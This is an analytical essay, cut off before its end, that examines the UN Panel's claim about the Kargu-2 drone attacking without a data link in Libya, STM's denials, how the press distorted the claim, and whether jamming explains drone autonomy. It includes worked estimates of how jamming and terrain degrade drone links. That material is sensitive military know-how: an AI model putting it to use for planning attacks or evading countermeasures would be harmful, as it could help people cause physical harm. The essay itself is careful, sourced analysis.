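# The Kargu-2 in Libya and the claim that its autonomy was a response to jamming

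## What the UN report said and what the Kargu-2 is

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (March 2021) said that Turkish-backed forces had used weapons programmed to be able to attack without a radio connection to an operator, such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. Some analysts explained this as a response to jamming, which overpowers a radio signal with a stronger one so that the receiver cannot use it. The same reasoning was later used to explain autonomy in drones in Ukraine.

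That claim combines three questions: whether any drone in Libya attacked without such a connection, whether jamming is the reason for building a drone that way, and whether the war in Ukraine supports that reasoning. All three go back to one paragraph in a 548-page document, so the exact wording of that paragraph matters.

The Panel reports to the UN Security Council on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in hitting the target. The drone's connection to its operator is a data link, a radio channel that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone.

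### The campaign around Tripoli

Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. The city was the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey backed the government forces, while the backers of Haftar's forces included the United Arab Emirates and Russia.

By the end of 2019 the fighting on the ground had stalled, with Haftar's forces holding the roads into Tripoli. The Panel said they also had the advantage in the air over most of the country, with jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II armed drones. The government forces had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 armed drones, but Haftar's forces could hit these on the ground at the Tripoli and Misrata airports. They also easily shot them down in flight with the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system supplied by the Emirates.

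Turkey signed a military cooperation agreement with the government on 27 November 2019, then sent frigates, Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, Korkut anti-aircraft guns and military advisers. By early 2020 Haftar had lost his advantage in the air, and Turkish equipment could come in through the western ports unchallenged.

On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. Government forces retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. By July the front lay in central Libya, around Sirte and Jufrah, and the two sides signed a ceasefire on 23 October. The Panel called Turkey's advanced military technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in the west. The famous paragraph that mentions the Kargu-2 is part of the Panel's account of how the balance shifted. It covers the whole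 campaign and includes two sentences on the drone.

### Paragraph 63, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 63 starts with Serraj's announcement, then covers the frigates, reconnaissance drones, howitzers and rocket launchers. In the first of the two sentences that follow, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by one kind of uncrewed weapon or another. In the second, it described how some of those weapons worked.

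In military English, to "engage" is to attack. "Remotely" is less clear, because it can mean under remote control or from far away. The Panel used the word loosely, since "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" in the report's next two paragraphs seem to cover all the uncrewed weapons together. The remote-control meaning would also fit poorly with the report's next sentence. *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (Axios, 2021) quoted the phrase with an ellipsis in place of "remotely".

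The sentence lists two main kinds of attacker, "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and adds "other loitering munitions". Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are ordinary armed drones like the Bayraktar, which a crew flies from the ground. "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" is the term diplomats use for weapons that pick their own targets. The sentence joins the two kinds with "or", and the Panel did not say which kind attacked any particular convoy or group of retreating soldiers. Under this wording, Bayraktars flown by crews could have hit every one of them.

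The end of the list is also unclear. "Other loitering munitions" implies that the Kargu-2 is one too, but not whether the rest also count as autonomous. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives onto radars, may be one of these other weapons. The Panel listed a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the arms transfers to the government forces, but did not name a state responsible. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, which covers 24 such weapons, Watts and Bode (2023) write that the Harpy searches an area for radar signals of a preset kind and attacks without immediate supervision. Its development began in the 1980s. A Harpy would not target a truck convoy, but it would fit the second sentence of the passage, which describes weapons that attack without a link and names no model.

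That second sentence describes the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This is about how someone had set the weapons up, and it does not report an attack. "Without requiring" is also weaker than "without", because a drone that doesn't need a data link may still have one and use it. The word "programmed" implies human involvement too. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts programming a drone for its mission as a form of human control.

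The Panel then called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The usual phrase, "fire and forget", describes a missile that needs no guidance after launch because the gunner has already found the target. Adding "find" at the end means that the weapon looks for its target after launch. This is the strongest wording in the passage and the only part that plainly points to a drone choosing what to attack. But it is a slogan, introduced by "in effect", and the Panel gave no technical description to support it.

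The UN report does not explicitly state that these weapons killed people, as Connecticut Public (2021) pointed out at the time. Its next paragraph says that Pantsir air defence systems "suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". Only a machine can be used in that role, so the losses were air defence vehicles and presumably their crews. Some readers took the passage as a statement that the weapons had killed people. James Vincent of The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the casualties to be Haftar's troops.

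The Panel did not explain in this passage why anyone had programmed the weapons to work without a link, or say that this was a response to jamming. It mentioned jamming in the next sentence, but there it was referring to Turkey's use of the Koral system to jam the drones of Haftar's forces. A hurried reader could easily conclude from the two sentences that jamming was the reason for the autonomy.

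### Where the information came from, and when

The Panel claimed "the highest achievable standard of proof" and reliance on corroborated evidence, while noting that the pandemic had restricted its travel. Its members got to Libya in late November 2020, after the ceasefire. For this part of the report they gave a single general footnote, which lists:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by the UN mission in Libya
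- a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre and an article from the Middle East Institute, both about how Turkey turned the war
- the Panel's own continuing analysis
- social media commentary

The footnote does not link particular sources to particular statements. Paragraph 63 has two more footnotes of its own, one for Serraj's announcement and one, reading only "Confidential source", for the Koral jamming. The two sentences on autonomous weapons have a reference to annex 30 but neither of these footnotes.

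Annex 30 is a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". Both the title and the drone's entry in the table of arms transfers to the government forces use "loitering munition" instead of "lethal autonomous weapons system". The annexes circulated only in the language of submission, so there is no translation that might clarify the wording. The Panel presented such infographics as the details and evidence of embargo violations. To establish a violation, it had to show that the drone had reached Libya and who had sent it. How the drone selected its targets did not affect that finding, which may be why there is so little on the subject.

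The table lists the Kargu-2 as "identified" on 27 May 2020, with Turkey responsible. (A nearby remark about wreckage imagery seems to belong to a different Turkish drone, the Anka.) Press accounts put the attack earlier. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dated the drone's use to March 2020, and bne IntelliNews's *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) referred to a "March 2020 skirmish".

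These dates do not contradict each other, because a weapon can be in use before the Panel identifies it. The same table says the Panel identified the T-122 Sakarya rocket launcher on 18 July 2020, but paragraph 63 describes it supporting the breakout from Tripoli, which was over by early June. Likewise, a drone identified in late May could well have been flying in March.

But the report gives little support for March either. Serraj announced the offensive on 27 March, the only March date in the paragraph, and the convoys came under attack "subsequently". Only four days of the month remained, and most of the retreat took place in April, May and early June. The press seems to have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the attack. The report supports no date more precise than the spring of 2020, and it does not describe any particular skirmish.

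### The drone

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, made by the Turkish defence company STM. One soldier can carry and launch it. According to STM's current product page, *KARGU*, it measures about 70 centimetres on each side unfolded, weighs 7.7 kilograms with its payload and can fly for 30 minutes. It carries a daylight camera and an infrared camera, and the operator controls it from a portable touchscreen unit. An early version could carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, according to Shephard Media's *STM’s Kargu passes precision strike test*.

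The Kargu-2 has a range of 6.5 kilometres with the control unit's own antenna and 10 kilometres with an external one, which suggests that the data link limits its range. The battery would allow 36 kilometres, based on half an hour of flight at the stated cruising speed of 20 metres a second.

Before the UN report, STM advertised the drone as having two modes. A June 2018 text reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) says one person can operate it "in both autonomous and manual modes". The text also advertises onboard image processing and machine learning for use against fixed or moving targets, "i.e. vehicle, person etc.", and an "autonomous and precise hit". sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) still gave much the same description in November 2020. Neither text defines the autonomous mode, which could mean anything from flying between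 map points to choosing whom to attack.

STM later changed its description of the drone. It now says that the drone navigates autonomously but that the strike is "fully performed by the operator", and it denies that the drone attacked on its own in Libya. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts compared the earlier and later texts in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They concluded that STM had most likely changed its language and not the machine, and that the UN report had likely prompted the change. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which description was accurate, since the company had a sales motive for the first and a reputation to protect with the second. STM still advertises automatic target recognition, but Bode and Watts found no published technical specifications for it.

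On its product page, STM offers what it calls a new pod and software that let the Kargu make its diving attack where satellite navigation, such as GPS, is jammed. An enemy can jam satellite navigation separately from the drone's data link. If STM added this ability after 2020, the Kargu of that year probably depended on satellite signals for at least some of its attacks.

Sources disagree on whether the Kargu-2 entered service in 2018 or 2020, but 2018 is the better date. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported the Kargu 2's first showing at an arms fair that year, with a range of 5 kilometres and an endurance of only 10 minutes. Watts and Bode record a Turkish order for the original Kargu in 2017, a strike test at Kırıkkale in July 2018 and, according to STM, delivery to the Turkish military in 2018. By June 2020 Turkey had ordered at least 500, and STM was saying that "field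 use" had improved the design. The 2020 date fits the expansion of the fleet. Some doubt remains about which version the army received first, because STM mostly writes just "Kargu", but nothing suggests that the drone was new to Turkish forces when it reached Libya. Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* (2025) put the number of user countries at more than ten.

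### Three things "without a data link" can mean

A drone can attack without a link in at least three ways, and they differ in who or what chooses the target.

The Kargu-2 can fly a preset route. A person enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation and dives, hitting whatever is at that location. STM called this "fire-and-forget" in its promotional video of April 2018, according to Bode and Watts. The method suits a parked aircraft or a fuel dump but is nearly useless against a moving convoy.

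It can also track a target that a person chose. The operator marks a truck on the video, and onboard software then follows the truck in the camera image and steers the drone for the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. The link has to work until the operator has marked the target, but the drone can still hit it if the link fails during the dive. STM lists "Optical Guidance and Target Tracking" among the Kargu's capabilities.

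The drone can also choose the target itself. Someone launches it towards an area with a description of what to look for, such as vehicles or people, and the software attacks something that matches without a person picking or approving that particular target. This autonomous target selection is what the International Committee of the Red Cross means by an autonomous weapon, which its 2021 statement, also reprinted by Rešlová, says can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" once someone has activated it. Selecting targets is technically harder, because the software has to find the target and tell it apart from everything else in view. UNIDIR thought the drones in Libya likely had some ability to pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps to tell people from cars.

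"Programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" fits all three possibilities. If the Kargu-2 attacked the moving convoys, that is evidence against its having flown to preset coordinates, and the word "find" suggests a drone that chooses its own targets. But a drone that kept following a truck its operator had marked would also fit most of the description, and the Kargu-2 could have done that using only the features its maker openly advertises.

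## Whether any drone in Libya attacked without a data link

If an operator with a working data link chose every target in Libya, there was no autonomous attack that jamming could explain. The dispute over whether there was one began in May 2021, two months after the Panel's report came out. UNIDIR credits Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, and the journalist David Hambling with bringing the report's passage on the Kargu-2 to public attention.

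### The case for an autonomous attack

Kallenborn was more careful than much of the coverage that cited him. In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), he said the Kargu-2 had clearly taken part in the conflict. He said it was unclear whether anyone had let it select its own target, or whether it had harmed anyone while acting autonomously. The UN report, he said, "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did".

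Paragraph 64 of the report supports him more than paragraph 63, where the "or" leaves open whether autonomous weapons hit anything. In paragraph 64, the Panel wrote that Haftar's retreating units faced "continual harassment" from armed drones "and" lethal autonomous weapons systems, and it called the two a highly effective combination against the Pantsir air defence systems. So the Panel believed that weapons of this class took part in the attacks and that they were programmed to work without a data link. It is reasonable to infer an autonomous attack from those two beliefs, but the Panel never did so for any particular strike.

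The evidence that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya is better than the evidence that it attacked there without a data link. Unnamed Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones had flown in Libya on multiple occasions, an admission against Turkey's interest because of the arms embargo. The same sources said that the drones flew autonomously only to reach the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

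Kallenborn also relied on what the drone could do. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knows whether the drone attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". He thought the only open question was whether an operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. But his claim that the weapon can attack autonomously depends heavily on STM's advertising, which never defined that mode.

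### The doubts

Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, disagreed with Kallenborn about the report. In the Verge article reprinted by Rešlová, he agreed that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that the Panel did not say how much control people had over the drone, or what effect it had. She also doubted that the case was new, since armies had used loitering munitions in several earlier conflicts and some manufacturers already claimed that theirs could act autonomously.

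Olivier Dujardin of the French research centre CF2R gives the most sceptical reading in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by Theatrum Belli. Going by STM's promotional videos, he says the drone tracks and dives onto a target its operator has marked, and keeps its link so that the operator can call off the attack. He argues that to know a drone was flying without a link, an observer would need equipment to intercept its radio traffic and would have to know its frequencies beforehand. Witnesses in Libya are unlikely to have had either. He suspects that the Panel extrapolated from the manufacturer's brochure.

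This is a strong argument against relying on bystanders or social media, but it doesn't apply to every source the Panel might have had. The Panel cited confidential military sources, and someone who had prepared the drones for launch would know their settings without intercepting anything. The Panel did not say whether it had spoken to such a person. Dujardin is less convincing when he says the technology did not yet allow such attacks. He gives the example of recognising faces in a complex scene with a small onboard computer, but a drone does not need to recognise faces to attack a convoy, and he accepts that drones could already recognise vehicles and people.

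Dujardin was also responding to the French version of the Panel's report, which makes a stronger claim than the English. The French says that the weapons were "réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (really in automatic homing mode), which is a plain statement about how they were operating. The English says only that they had "in effect" a certain "capability". The Panel wrote in English, so the French wording adds no evidence.

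Two years later, Bode and Watts concluded in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, much as McDonald had, that the Kargu-2 may well have been technically able to track and strike targets autonomously, but that it "remains unclear" whether anyone used it that way in Libya. At one point, however, they overstated the UN report, summarising it as an allegation that government forces had struck with the Kargu-2 "without immediate human supervision".

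Bode and Watts cited only the Panel's March 2021 report for the allegation itself. Kallenborn did the same when he returned to the case in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). Neither work cites a later Panel report that confirms, changes or withdraws the claim, so the public evidence seems to have hardly grown since 2021.

### What STM denied

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, responded in June 2021 that the company used autonomous technology mostly for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart, and that the drone was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets". A spokesperson later said that the drone "cannot attack a target until the operator tells it to do so". According to Bode and Watts, the spokesperson also called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified". In an interview relayed by The EurAsian Times, Güleryüz said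 of autonomous technologies in general that "we are not there yet".

Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied the attack, but he contradicted Güleryüz about the technology. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He based his denial on procedure, saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear mechanism for giving the final order. That is weaker than saying the drone lacks the capability. The mechanism may also not have applied to everyone who launched the Kargu-2s, because the Panel did not say whether the crews were Turkish or Libyan, and a Turkish chain of command would not necessarily bind Libyans.

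STM had reasons to deny the story. It is state-owned, and the Panel had just found Turkey in breach of the embargo for sending this drone. STM was also selling the Kargu abroad. It said the drone's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only" in a July 2021 press release announcing an export deal.

STM has since become more willing to call its drones autonomous. In a later release about a Kargu that homes on radio signals, it called the drone "fully autonomous". In a video that STM (2025) showed at an Istanbul arms fair, six Kargus detect a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel, then split up automatically to attack both. These newer products are poor evidence about a drone from 2020. But the change in wording suggests that STM chooses how to describe autonomy partly by what it expects customers to want, so neither its early advertising nor its denial deserves much weight.

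STM denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command, but this leaves open whether it can finish an attack if the link fails after the command. Dujardin's account of the drone suggests that it can. If a Kargu-2 did that in Libya, STM's statement would be true. The Panel's statement that the weapons did not require data connectivity would also be true, at least for the final dive, and only the Panel's word "find" would be wrong.

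### From "programmed to attack" to a first killing

Most of the early stories included a "may" or an "if confirmed", but the details changed as outlets retold them. Axios opened by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own attacked soldiers". This combines a claim about what the drone can do with a claim that it attacked, and is easy to read as saying that the drone selected the soldiers. The story carried by Connecticut Public said that, according to the UN report, a lethal autonomous weapon had "made its wartime debut".

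CNET's story, as reproduced in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted paragraph 63 without the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" and without an ellipsis. This left autonomous weapons as the only attackers in the sentence.

Other outlets mixed the Panel's words with the manufacturer's. According to The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, the UN report stated that the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode". That phrase is not in paragraph 63, though it resembles STM's old advertising of "autonomous and manual modes". Al-Monitor did the reverse and described the product in almost exactly the Panel's words, writing that the Kargu-2 in autonomous mode can attack without data connectivity between operator and munition. A reader of both articles could think that the UN and the manufacturer had independently confirmed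 each other.

The reports of deaths came partly from a misreading of paragraph 64. The phrase "significant casualties" there describes the Pantsirs, which the sentences before and after also mention, but The Verge took it to mean losses among Haftar's troops. Bode and Watts read the phrase as referring to casualties in the battle generally and took it as a hint that the strikes had harmed people. George Mason University wrote that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties. Its article opens by stating that a drone "autonomously attacked soldiers", but a few paragraphs later Kallenborn says that nobody knows whether this happened.

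By 2025 some writers had dropped the caveats. Hearne (2025), in *Terminators*, sets the scene in Tripoli on 27 March 2020, the day the prime minister announced the offensive. He calls it the first known operation in which "killer robots" tracked, targeted and killed people. Even Kallenborn, in the same year, described the UN report as alleging that a Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, and left out the possibility that ordinary armed drones had done it.

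### The Harpy and the Warmate

Nearly all of this coverage was about the Kargu-2, but the Panel wrote of "systems" in the plural. One of the others could be the Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives onto radars without needing a data link. It can wait over an area for up to nine hours, according to the article in Rešlová.

The Panel may have had the Harpy partly in mind, but this is an inference that no source states. The Panel credited the autonomous weapons, together with ordinary armed drones, with defeating the Pantsirs, which use radar to find their targets, and the Harpy is designed to destroy air defence radars. If the Panel was thinking partly of Harpys, then "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" accurately describes a weapon dating from the 1980s, and a drone in Libya could have attacked without a data link even if the Kargu-2 did nothing unusual.

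The inference has weak points. The Panel named the Kargu-2 as its example, not the Harpy, and gave no account of a Harpy attacking anything. It also wrote that Pantsirs were lost even when their crews had the radar off and were relying on cameras. A Harpy would have had no signal to follow, so something else must have destroyed those Pantsirs, and the Harpy could explain at most part of the passage.

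A photograph posted in April 2020 showed the body of a third loitering munition in Libya, a Polish Warmate. Bode and Watts report that its manufacturer, WB Group, confirmed the identification. A Polish military magazine speculated that the drone came from Turkey, which bought Warmates in 2018, and that it was damaged before it could be used. WB Group advertises an autonomous attack mode for the larger Warmate 2, but only against "selected targets" that the drone then tracks on video. The Warmate 2 might therefore also be able to finish an attack without a data link after a person has chosen the target.

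### The records that would settle it

Pictures of the attacks would not show whether a person or the software chose the targets. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Film from the ground would show a small drone diving at something. Video recorded on the operator's control unit would be more useful, because it would show that the link was working when the picture arrived. Even then, the software could have picked the target.

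Wreckage is similarly limited as evidence. Kallenborn suggests two hardware tests: a drone that cannot receive remote commands almost certainly operated autonomously, and a drone without a specialised AI chip probably has no autonomous capability. The first test cannot help with the Kargu-2, which has a radio for its operator whether or not it is operating autonomously. The second could at best rule autonomy out, since finding such a chip would not show that anyone had let the drone choose a target. Autonomous and operator-controlled use may differ by a single software setting, and the drone's memory may be encrypted or may not survive the explosion in readable form.

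The most useful record would be a flight log that showed when the data link was working, whether an operator marked a target and when the attack order came. The mission file and software version loaded before launch would show what the drone could do if the link failed. Crew members could say which mode they used and what their orders were, though they might have reason to protect themselves or Turkey. Intercepted radio traffic could include orders about autonomous use or show whether video and commands were still being transmitted during an attack. Turkey is the most likely to have most of this evidence, since it supplied the drone and ran signals intelligence for the offensive.

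## Whether jamming explains the design

A flight log might show that a Kargu-2 attacked without a data link, but not why someone had set the drone up to do so. Jamming is a common explanation for autonomy in attack drones and is easy to apply to Libya, but named analysts who apply it to the Kargu-2 are much harder to find.

Scientific American comes close to attributing the Kargu-2's autonomy to jamming. It reports the view of unnamed "observers" that the main advantage of autonomous munitions over remote-controlled drones is that they still work when the enemy jams communications, but it mentions the rumours about Libya only as a possible early use of such weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that worry about jamming drives the development of weapons that can keep fighting when cut off from human control, and it lists Libya as a case of autonomous weapons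 in use. It also gives speed and cost as reasons for autonomy, and does not say which of the three reasons applied to the Kargu-2.

Some of the best-known commentary on the case doesn't mention jamming. Kallenborn's 2025 essay names the Kargu-2, but the advantages of autonomy it discusses are speed and the ability to use more drones than people could control. Neither he nor McDonald mentions jamming in the comments that Rešlová reprints, nor does UNIDIR's commentary. So the jamming argument is mostly a general one about autonomous weapons, and how well it applies to the Kargu-2 depends on the details.

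### The argument and the geometry behind it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An enemy can jam a drone's data link.
2. A drone that needs the link then fails.
3. Software that recognises targets on board removes the need for the link.
4. So forces that face jamming, or expect it, will adopt such software.

How much a drone needs its link depends on how it finds targets. According to Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a munition that homes on radar signals can work without a link. One that finds its target by camera, like the Kargu-2, needs a link to a human operator until it has locked on. Aviram expects affordable, reliable target recognition to make the link optional for camera-guided munitions too, but five years after the fighting in Libya still described this as a future development. Cruder target recognition could have been in use earlier.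 UNIDIR expected the first users of autonomous weapons to be those willing to try "highly imperfect weapons", with little concern for the harm to bystanders.

If the jammer is near the target, the link is most vulnerable there. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. Suppose the operator and the jammer have identical transmitters, and the drone is 5 kilometres from the operator and 0.5 kilometres from the jammer. The jammer is ten times closer, so the drone receives the jammer's signal 10² = 100 times as strongly as the operator's commands.

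The video is more likely than the commands to get through, because its receiver is with the operator, and a jammer next to the target is about as far from the operator as the drone is. If the drone's transmitter is also as strong as the jammer, the video and the jamming reach the operator at roughly equal strength. That may still ruin the picture, but the jammer's advantage is about a hundred times smaller than it is against the commands.

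Real jammers often do worse than this because their operators may not know which frequency the drone is using. A jammer that spreads its power evenly over a band 100 times as wide as the drone's channel loses its whole advantage in this example. A more powerful transmitter or a directional antenna can help either the jammer or the drone's radio link.

If the operator marks a truck earlier, when the drone is 3.5 kilometres from the operator and 2 kilometres from the jammer, the jamming is only about three times as strong as the commands, which a well-designed link might survive. The drone can then follow the truck by camera and no longer needs the link. Marking from farther away makes tracking harder, because the truck is smaller in the picture and the software has to follow it for longer. At 20 metres a second, the drone covers 2 kilometres in 100 seconds and the last 500 metres in 25.

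A jammer near the target is a good reason to build terminal guidance, which STM advertises. It is a weaker reason to build autonomous target selection, which jamming would also have to explain to account for the "find" in the Panel's "fire, forget and find". Autonomous selection is only necessary if the link fails before the operator can find and mark a target. To cause that, the enemy would need powerful jammers, or many of them, covering most of the flight.

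### Satellite navigation

A drone that can recognise a truck but has lost its link to its operator still needs a way to reach the right area. In 2020 drones usually used satellite navigation for this, which an enemy can also jam. *The AI Risk Spectrum* conflates losing the link with losing GPS when it describes places without GPS as ones where human control "becomes impossible". An operator with a working video link can often steer a drone by sight without GPS.

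STM had a project called KERKES to let drones navigate without satellites. The drone works out its position by comparing what its camera sees with a stored map. According to STM (2022), Turkey's defence industry agency signed the contract on 23 August 2019, and the company announced delivery in October 2022. It said that small drones would "now be able to" carry out missions without GPS. The government offensive began in March 2020, seven months after the contract was signed and two and a half years before STM announced delivery.

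STM fitted the system to other drones before the Kargu. STM's *GNSS Independent Operation Capability UAVs* announces that the company has completed the work on its Togan drone, with combat drones "on the horizon". Azman, in *IDEF25 KERKES to Allow STM's UAVs to Navigate GPS Free*, reports that STM showed the system on the Togan and another drone, the Boyga, at the Istanbul arms fair in 2025. Scott (2026), in *STM Integrates EW Payload onto Kargu Drone for Stand-In Jamming*, reports that by July 2026 the Kargu could also fly missions without satellite navigation.

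The Kargu-2s in Libya therefore probably did not have this system, although a prototype is possible. If the enemy jammed only the data link, a Kargu-2 without the system could still fly to an area by GPS and, if its software was good enough, look for a target there. If the enemy jammed only GPS, the operator could fly it by video. If the enemy jammed both, it would have to navigate mostly by its motion sensors, whose errors build up quickly, unless it was already following a target. Some jammers block both at once, including the Ukrainian Bukovel system that Aviram describes. The autonomy attributed to the Kargu-2 would have protected it against only some of the jamming a serious opponent could do.

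### Who was jamming whom in Libya

The jamming explanation has two versions. One is that jamming in Libya led someone to set the drones to attack without a link to an operator. The other is that the designers expected jamming in some future conflict and built the drone accordingly. The first version requires evidence that Haftar's side was jamming, or that Turkey thought it would.

Most of the jamming that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya describes came from government forces, the side with the supposedly jam-proof Kargu-2. This includes the jamming in the passage that made the Kargu-2 famous. The government's Koral system jammed Haftar's drones, and his Pantsir crews relied on cameras to avoid government jamming. The Panel lists the Koral as identified in Libya on 23 October 2019, seven months before the Kargu-2.

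The Koral's role is somewhat uncertain. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a system for jamming or deceiving radars. It records a radar's signal and sends back a copy, which can be altered to create false readings. That is better suited to jamming the Pantsirs, which use radar, than a drone's data link. The paper also reports attempts to disrupt the communications of Haftar's Wing Loong drones, but it does not name the equipment or say that the attempts succeeded. Some other Turkish jammer may have done part of what the Panel credits to the Koral, but Turkish equipment would still have been jamming Haftar's forces.

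Turkish jamming could in principle have disrupted Turkish drones too if they used the same frequencies, and it would not have stopped a Kargu-2 that needed no link. This is speculation, though, and the Bayraktars are evidence against jamming from either side having made links unusable. Crews flew the Bayraktars by data link, and Barrie and colleagues report that the drones attacked Pantsirs during the siege of the al-Watiya air base, which fell in May 2020. The government side lost at least 18 drones in the war, mostly Bayraktars, but the Panel attributes the losses it explains to Pantsirs and attacks on airfields. The comparison is imperfect because a Bayraktar is much larger and flies much higher than a Kargu-2, so its link may have survived jamming that would have cut off a small quadcopter near the ground.

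Haftar's side had some means of jamming. The Panel's table of arms transfers to his forces includes an anti-drone gun made by Dahua, a Chinese company, which the Panel identified on 20 March 2020, a week before the government announced its offensive. An anti-drone gun is typically a hand-held jammer that a soldier points at a drone. The Panel notes that this model is commercially available and names no state as the supplier. The entry doesn't record how many guns arrived or whether anyone used one against a Kargu-2. If a soldier in a convoy had such a gun, the situation would be very close to the distance example, with the jammer beside the target, and terminal guidance would be enough to deal with the jamming in many cases.

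The Russian private military company Wagner may have had better equipment. By the Panel's estimate, 800 to 1,200 Wagner operatives supported Haftar's forces in 2019 and 2020, and their tasks included "providing electronic counter-measures expertise". The phrase could mean jamming drones, jamming radars, or helping Haftar's forces cope with Turkish jamming. Wagner units retreated with Haftar's forces that spring, so their specialists could have been near the convoys that government drones were attacking.

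Turkey also had a recent reason to worry about Russian methods. In late February 2020 it began a large drone campaign against Syrian government forces in Idlib and destroyed many vehicles in the first days. Syrian and Russian forces then adapted, according to Barrie and colleagues, and their air defences and electronic warfare made the drones somewhat less effective. This was only weeks before the offensive in Libya. A Turkish officer who had just seen that might well have wanted drones that could operate without a data link. I think this is the best evidence for this version of the explanation, but it concerns other drones in another country.

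Turkish accounts of how crews used the drone are hard to reconcile with a fear of jamming. Military sources told Al-Monitor that operators decided on each strike once the drone was over the target area. They would have needed the link at the end of the flight, where a jammer beside the target is strongest. Demir said in TurDef that people also control the navigation to the target, which would normally require the link for the whole flight. Both accounts come from people with a reason to stress human control, but if either is accurate, the crews were not using the drone's autonomy to get around jamming near the target.

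### What the designers could have expected

STM was advertising an autonomous mode and onboard machine learning by June 2018, nearly two years before the offensive. Jamming in Libya therefore cannot explain why the company offered these features, although it could explain why a crew switched one on. Weekly Worker's *Rise of the killer machines* dates a "fully autonomous" Kargu to 2017, but it is a poor source for this because it also says that the Harpy, which homes in on radars, identifies people by their faces.

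The designers had good reason to expect jamming. Russian-backed forces had already jammed Ukrainian drones in eastern Ukraine. In January 2018, Russia's defence ministry said that electronic warfare and air defences had stopped 13 improvised flying bombs sent to attack Russian bases in Syria, as Barrie and colleagues report. Anyone designing a small attack drone in Turkey that year would probably have known about both.

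The KERKES contract is firmer evidence, because it shows that Turkey was paying to overcome one kind of jamming before the Kargu-2 appeared in Libya. But the contract concerns satellite navigation, and the Kargu's advertised target recognition is older than the contract. In the 2022 announcement, STM also said that an enemy can easily disrupt radio services. Güleryüz added that when there is "no communication" the system estimates the drone's position, "allowing strikes against targets detected by artificial intelligence and deep learning techniques".

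This statement is close to the jamming argument, and it comes from the head of the company that makes the Kargu. But he was talking about KERKES two years after the fighting in Libya, and "no communication" may refer to satellite signals rather than the data link. He also didn't say whether a person would approve the strike. His statement makes it more likely that STM had jamming in mind when it developed autonomous features, but it doesn't show that jamming was why STM gave the Kargu target recognition.

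### Other reasons to build the drone this way

Buildings and hills can weaken a radio link even without jamming. If an operator holds the antenna 2 metres above the ground, 100 metres behind a building 10 metres high, the straight line from the antenna over the roof rises 8 metres in every 100, so 5 kilometres away it is about 400 metres up. The building blocks the direct path to a drone flying lower than that. Some signal bends around obstacles, and a crew can look for a better position, but this would have been a routine problem on the edge of a city like Tripoli, and it gets worse as the drone dives.

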